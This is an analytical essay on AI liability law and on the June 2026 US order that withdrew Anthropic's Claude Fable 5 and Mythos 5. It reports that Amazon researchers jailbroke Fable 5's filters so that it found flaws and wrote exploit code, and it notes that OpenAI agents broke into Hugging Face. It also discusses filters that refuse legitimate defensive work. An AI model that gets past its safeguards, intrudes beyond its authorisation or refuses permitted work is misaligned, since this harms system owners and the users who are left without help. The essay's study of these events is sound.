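The Directive overrides such a cap, but only for the harm it covers. If injuries and lost private data made up a quarter of the users' losses, the vendor would have to pay that quarter, which is less than the half at which the fix breaks even. The vendor's share also depends on how many victims claim. If the Directive covered 60% of the losses and victims recovered 70% of that, the vendor would pay 42%, which is still too little to justify the fix. The Directive therefore gives makers of cars and medical devices a much stronger reason to invest in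 security than it gives makers of office software or payment agents.

### How far national laws have got

Each EU country has to write the Product Liability Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress.

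Germany published its new product liability law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Its parliament added a rule that lets courts order evidence from companies and authorities that are not parties to the case. This would help someone harmed by a product built on another company's model, although the model's developer could still refuse to reveal its trade secrets. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had promised to meet the directive's deadline but had published no draft by 4 December. A victim in a country that misses the deadline would probably have to rely on the country's older law or sue the state for being late.

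National laws will also differ, although the Directive generally forbids countries from making the rules stricter or looser. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that have kept the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft leaves it out. A manufacturer could therefore owe compensation for a completely new kind of attack in Finland but not in Denmark. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording for the rule on excessive difficulty of proof, which may conflict with the Directive.

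In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to close some of the remaining gaps. It would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims under national law, including some claims for financial loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members asked for AI liability rules again. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

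Neither argument quite fits the problem. The Product Liability Directive already treats software that injures someone much like a charger that does, and such a rule is missing mainly for other kinds of loss. The AI Act does not compensate victims. Stanciuc also mentions a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for liability rules covering companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He made it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Such rules could help victims of runaway agents, but not someone who loses her savings to a fraudster who used a chatbot to write a letter.

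Italy has gone further on its own. Mondaq describes a decree, in force since 30 September, under which anyone harmed by an AI system can ask for disclosure of evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and claim directly against the responsible party's insurer. The decree also makes it a crime to omit required safeguards from a high-risk system, or to alter such a system unlawfully, if this endangers life or safety. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed in October that software and AI should count as products, and it expects to report in late 2027.

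### American laws on frontier models

Making vendors pay for breaches can also make them too cautious. Suppose the fix in the first example also blocked legitimate requests worth $2 million to users. Its total cost would then be $4 million, more than the $3.6 million it would save, so it would no longer be worth making. But a vendor that had to pay for all losses from breaches and none from blocked requests would still gain $1.6 million by making it.

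Some security researchers fear a similar effect from new American state laws on frontier models, the most capable general models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills in seven states. It was published by disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for people who report security flaws. Four of the bills had become law by August: California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Public Act 26-15.

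The bills require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents. Some states' bills also require audits. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of the ten bills puts a duty on researchers, makes their work an offence or gives them a safe harbour.

The four laws cover only catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The $45 million breach in the first example is less than a twentieth of that amount. The penalties do not compensate victims, and in California, for instance, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. People harmed by ordinary attacks therefore depend on their contracts and on general negligence and product-liability law, which courts have only begun to apply to chatbots.

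disclose.io agrees that thresholds this high, read literally, leave security testing alone, but it is concerned about how companies comply. A developer has to write down how it will reduce the risk that its model causes a catastrophic cyberattack. It can't wait to see what damage each request does, so it restricts the skills that could in theory lead to a catastrophe. A tester who wants to show how an intruder could combine two flaws in one hospital's server needs some of the same skills as someone attacking a power grid. When her request is ambiguous, the developer has one more reason to refuse it, and most of the bills give the developer no reason to check whether the hospital agreed to the test.

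disclose.io calls this an inference and points out that developers refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The refusals that Campbell and colleagues measured came from models released in 2024, which supports that point. Nobody has yet shown that the laws made refusals more common, and it would be hard to show. Developers tend to run the same filters across the whole country, so there is no unaffected state to compare with, and they had other reasons to tighten their filters in 2026, including break-ins by their own agents. The inference is still plausible, because a refusal costs the developer little, while a missed attack could put it in breach of its own published framework.

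The wording of each bill affects how strong this incentive is. A Michigan bill lists "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk, without distinguishing a criminal from a tester with a signed contract. The four laws instead cover conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a tester who directs each step, but it could include an automated scanner that a tester starts with the owner's permission and leaves to run.

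Connecticut's law avoids this problem. An intrusion counts as a cyberattack there only if it happens "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and harms the integrity or availability of systems or data. If a hospital hires a firm to test its network and the firm's AI agent crashes a server, the crash is not a cyberattack as long as the agent stayed within the permission the hospital gave. It would be a cyberattack if the agent went beyond that permission into a supplier's network and crashed a server there.

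The phrase "exceeds granted authorization" resembles the wording of the federal anti-hacking law, so courts may face similar arguments about what counts as permission. The definition also seems to leave out an intruder who copies patients' records without changing them, since copying harms neither integrity nor availability.

disclose.io recommends Connecticut's definition to other states but stresses that it is not a safe harbour. It keeps authorised tests out of the risk that a developer has to plan for, but the developer remains free to treat such a test as misuse and refuse to help. A rule against that would need some way for testers to prove their permission. Unless somebody other than the developer did the checking, testers would probably face the same identity checks and unexplained rejections that some applicants to OpenAI's programme reported.

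### Hardening police face recognition

The American laws concern general models and catastrophes, so they have little bearing on people who try to avoid surveillance. The AI Act does affect them. It treats police software that searches crowds for faces as high-risk, so under Article 15 the vendor will have to make it resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses. That includes a demonstrator who wears printed glasses to mislead the cameras, because she has no authorisation from the police and the article makes no exception for people whom a system watches. A scarf does not exploit a flaw in the software in the same way, but the article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people, which might cover scarves too.

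There is a good argument for hardening even this software. Sharif and co-workers printed glasses that could make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for a chosen person, so a burglar could use a similar pair to send the police to an innocent man's door. But adversarial training usually makes a system err more often, possibly more for some groups than for others, and the extra mistakes could lead to wrongful arrests.

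Existing rules deal with this by limiting how the police use the software, but they don't regulate its robustness. The AI Act bans live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. It also bans building face databases by untargeted scraping, which gives people whose photographs are online a protection that tools such as Fawkes could not reliably provide. Italy's decree requires a judge's permission for biometric identification, limits its duration and the databases the police may search, and requires them to delete unlawful results. A trained officer must also review any AI output before the police act on it against someone.

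These limits could protect a demonstrator better than a weak system would, if the police obey them. But they apply only in that police force's jurisdiction. The vendor can sell the same hardened system to a government that has no such limits, unless export controls prevent it.

Police forces in the EU will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they first use it. That would be a natural time to ask whether the software should be able to recognise someone who is trying to hide, though the Act does not specifically require them to ask.

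The benchmarks could allow for it without a change in the law, since Article 15 asks only for security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". They could require police software to resist impersonation but let it return no match when it detects an altered face. This would protect the innocent man from the burglar's trick and leave the demonstrator unnamed. But the police could then single out the people whom the detector flags, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warned about altered photographs. The rules would also have to stop the police from treating a flag as grounds for suspicion, which Article 15 does not do.

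## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models within hours by sending it a private letter, the day after officials heard about a jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was, who should judge that, and how long a company should get to respond. The EU, by contrast, gives companies years of notice before its AI rules take effect.

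### Before the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block the use of these hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had helped the company attack those filters for thousands of hours in total.

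Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) describes how President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's products. Anthropic had asked for contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain.

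Officials also worried about who had access to the Mythos models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. The Post reported that officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

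On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licences, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and runs its models in Amazon's cloud. Soon after the release, Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's filters. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan.

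On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan, whose account relies on two people familiar with Amazon, add that Jassy said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called officials that evening and the next morning.

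On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw anything, according to officials quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

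At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody at about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

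### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, publicly set out the government's position the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that a White House official had told Politico that officials had been "begging them for hours" to cooperate.

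The decision was easier to defend that Friday than it is in hindsight. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without strong filters. A credible tester had got past the filters within two days of release, and officials could not know what two more weeks of testing would show. If the flaw was as bad as they feared, waiting a few days could have done far more harm than an unnecessary pause.

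That reasoning supports a pause on Fable 5, but it does not explain the order on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past and went only to selected organisations. The quarrel over the Glasswing list explains the Mythos 5 order better. Officials also gave reporters different conditions for ending the controls. One told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could resolve the dispute, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that another said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic could not have met that second condition by fixing the model.

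### The case against the order

Anthropic said on the evening of the order that it had seen only a narrow jailbreak. By its account, the flaws found in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. It wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names three less capable models that found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models Anthropic tried could also write the code that exploited the single flaw. Anthropic says it reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, but it has an obvious interest in the result, and Amazon's paper is not public.

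The closest thing to an independent assessment came from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked the model to do ordinary defensive work. She argues that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

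The administration then described the researcher Anthropic had consulted, evidently Moussouris, as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security start-up, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had 54 signatures on 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, including those of security chiefs at large companies. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also asked the government to make its rules openly and, according to Defense One (2026), to give companies "appropriate time" to fix problems.

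In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said that Mythos 5 stands out because it can search an enormous program for hours and combine the flaws it finds into a complete working attack. He pointed out that Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do this. He also thought that Anthropic had partly brought the trouble on itself by advertising Mythos as far beyond every other model.

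The letter was open to criticism. Moussouris acknowledged that people had signed it without reading Amazon's paper. SC Media reports that Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, found the letter's statements contradictory and pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos. If other models are nearly as good as Fable 5, defenders lost little when it was unavailable for a few weeks, and if it is much better, attackers would want it too. The signatories can answer this by distinguishing the common skill in Amazon's report from the rare one that Fable 5's filters still blocked, but then the loss of Fable 5 itself is a weak complaint. Their stronger point was that if the government punishes a company because its model can find flaws, other companies may remove that ability from their models.

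### What is documented

The order and its terms are well documented, but much of the account of why officials acted comes from anonymous sources. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, has given the fullest official account on the record. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an assessment of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called.

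| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Commerce demanded licences for both models on 12 June | Anthropic's statement, Kessler's testimony and a letter seen by reporters |
| Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's filters | Anthropic, and Moussouris, who read the paper |
| Jassy's call led to the order | Unnamed people; Amazon will not discuss it |
| The NSA checked Amazon's findings | An unnamed White House official |
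| Anthropic had 90 minutes to act | An unnamed source close to Anthropic |
| Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Sacks, by name, and unnamed officials |
| A company with Chinese ties had access to Mythos | Unnamed sources in the press |

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Reports that someone linked to China already had access are much less certain. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in its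 conversations with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

It is also uncertain whether the order had a political motive. Stamos suggested that worried officials may have overreacted to something they did not fully understand or, less charitably, that they wanted an excuse to punish a company out of favour. On 27 August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights with one of its two supply-chain designations, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld the other. Both rulings concern the Pentagon, so they are only indirect evidence of Commerce's motives.

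### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by 14 June, but the talks had ended without a deal by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it. The text appears in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The model with fewer safeguards returned first, which makes sense if the government cared most about knowing who the users were.

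The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department "reserves the right" to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

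Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises:

- Government partners will get early access to its most capable models and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It will help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

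Most of this resembles what the June executive order had invited developers to do, but Anthropic now knows that the controls may return if it stops. Bove points out that the company had also filed for a stock-market listing, and that investors would worry if the government could switch off its products at will.

### Who bore the cost

Anthropic lost sales and had to negotiate under threat, but many other people lost something too.

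- **Customers** went without Fable 5 for 18 days. They had only had it for three, so few had built anything important on it. The more lasting cost is that they now have to plan for a model to vanish overnight. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of the people who use AI.
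- **Non-citizen staff** at Anthropic lost access to models their own company had made. The letter of 26 June let them use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.
- **Allied agencies and companies** got no exemption. Read literally, the order covered the British institute that had just helped to test Fable 5's filters. At the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos 5 access for its foreign partners. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.
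- **Defenders** in the Glasswing programme lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Those outside it lost a tool that already refused much of their work.

The withdrawal probably helped Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 held the best score among available models on one test of long office tasks while Fable 5 was offline. Five Democratic senators wrote in a U.S. Senate letter of 3 August 2026 that the share price of a Chinese laboratory under American sanctions roughly doubled after the shutdown. Share prices have many causes, but it was reasonable to guess that foreign buyers would look for a supplier Washington could not switch off. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the "willingness to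 arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models" undercut the government's own programme to sell American AI abroad.

### What the new filter blocks

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the filter flags a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

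The filter seems to do little to hinder an attacker. A blocked user may get much the same help from the replacement, Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 also keeps the underlying ability, and Tom's Hardware adds that the filter recognises one known technique and does nothing about undiscovered ones.

The burden of the filter falls mostly on programmers. Anthropic concedes that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure.

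Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would only unlock something harmless. Anthropic says Amazon's technique did just that. Users had complained that the safeguards were too broad even before the order, and the open letter's signatories recalled that security specialists had joked about them on launch day. Moussouris predicted that any repair would weaken the model for defenders, which was partly right, since Anthropic admits that the repair causes more false alarms.

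The senators' letter gives an example of the problems such refusals can cause. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work.

### The rules since June

The government soon put pressure on OpenAI too. On 26 June the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". No letter or licence has been reported, and after what had happened to Anthropic, the government may not have needed one. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary scheme.

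Kessler also explained that Commerce can act quickly by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. Other departments normally review licence applications, but they do not have to approve such a letter, and he said they had not reviewed this one. Democrats on the committee objected to making policy through private letters, and a Republican asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

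The five senators asked the administration to state its standards and legal authority and to give companies a way to appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a danger serious enough to justify restrictions. They gave the administration 30 days to answer and called for Congress to write the rules into law. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer.

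The administration has moved the other way. In August the White House confirmed discussing a framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic, but said it did not plan to publish the details. According to Semafor, developers are supposed to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The outlet's columnist thinks the secrecy matters less than it seems, though he notes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. He reasons that the science is too young for a real safety certificate, and that the tests mainly give the government early warning of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private.

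That is a good reason to hide the results and the test questions, but not the standard itself or what happens to a model that fails. MLCommons kept its jailbreak prompts secret but published its marking scheme, and the government could do the same. Otherwise a company cannot know in advance whether a flaw is bad enough to get its product withdrawn, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two companies alike. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top models of American developers and leave out cheaper ones, although some cheaper models could do everything described in Amazon's report.

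The legal basis for the June order is still uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the export rules were not written for a public service whose users send requests and never receive the model. Anthropic complied, and its lawsuits over the Pentagon's actions did not test the order's legal basis.

A new export rule, which took effect on 19 November, left the question open. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule formally removed a 2025 control on the weights of the most advanced models, part of a package the administration had already said it would not enforce. The rule also extends export controls to data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since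 the provider sends the customer nothing, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule covers chips and not chatbots, but it may make it easier for the government to claim control over remote use of chatbots too. For the models themselves, the tool Commerce has actually used is still the private letter.

### Who now has a reason to report

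Anthropic had far less time than coordinated disclosure usually allows. Carlini had given OpenAI 90 days, but Anthropic got 90 minutes, according to its side. Anthropic had the new filter that the government eventually accepted ready within 18 days, so even a three-week deadline would have been enough.

People who want a flaw dealt with at once have learned from the withdrawal that officials act faster than companies. Jassy's warning reached the treasury secretary on a Thursday, and the model was withdrawn by Friday night. Few people who find flaws can contact the treasury secretary directly, but the executive order provides for a clearinghouse that would probably sort jailbreak reports and might be open to anyone.

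People who depend on the model have the opposite incentive when they find a flaw. A hospital's security officer who discovers a narrow jailbreak in the tool she uses to find weaknesses in the hospital's systems might reasonably keep quiet, since reporting it could lead to everyone losing the tool, including her. Researchers may also hesitate to publish, or to comment on others' findings, after seeing how the administration treated Moussouris. In both cases the flaw stays unfixed for longer. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to monitor its reporting channels around the clock, which may make people more willing to use them.

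The withdrawal gives companies a reason to tell the government sooner about flaws in their own models and to stop arguing about how serious those flaws are. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the withdrawal would not have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A company's safest response to any report is now to pause access quickly or broaden its filters, even if the report has little merit. But a company that searches hard for jailbreaks in its own models produces evidence that could get them taken off the market, so it also has a reason to search less or record less of what it finds.

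The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting could help, though it would not have settled this dispute. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low for what it adds to an attacker's abilities, because other models could do the same things. It might score high for ease of use and discovery, because the technique was fairly simple and widely known by the weekend. Officials and companies would still have to agree how to weigh the scores.

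Rivals are the hardest case, because a report can remove a competitor's product. A rival benefits from reporting a flaw if its expected gain from a shutdown is greater than its expected loss from making officials more likely to treat it the same way later. Suppose a shutdown costs the company affected $100 million and brings the rival $20 million in new business, and a report has an even chance of causing one. The rival's expected gain is $10 million. If reporting also created an even chance that the rival's own model would be shut down, its expected loss would be $50 million, so it would do better to report the flaw privately to the competitor.

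The deterrent works only if officials treat all companies alike. One official told Axios that no other company's models had reached the level of Mythos, so in June a rival could report Anthropic without much fear for itself. A rival on good terms with the administration might feel safe even after its models reached that level.

Amazon does not fit this pattern well. It had invested billions in Anthropic and gained nothing obvious from the shutdown, and its researchers had good reason to test a model that Amazon was hosting. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* calls Amazon's double role as investor and finder of the flaw "uncomfortable". Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. The next person to find such a flaw will expect export controls, but will not know what standard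 officials would apply, because the White House has chosen not to publish it.
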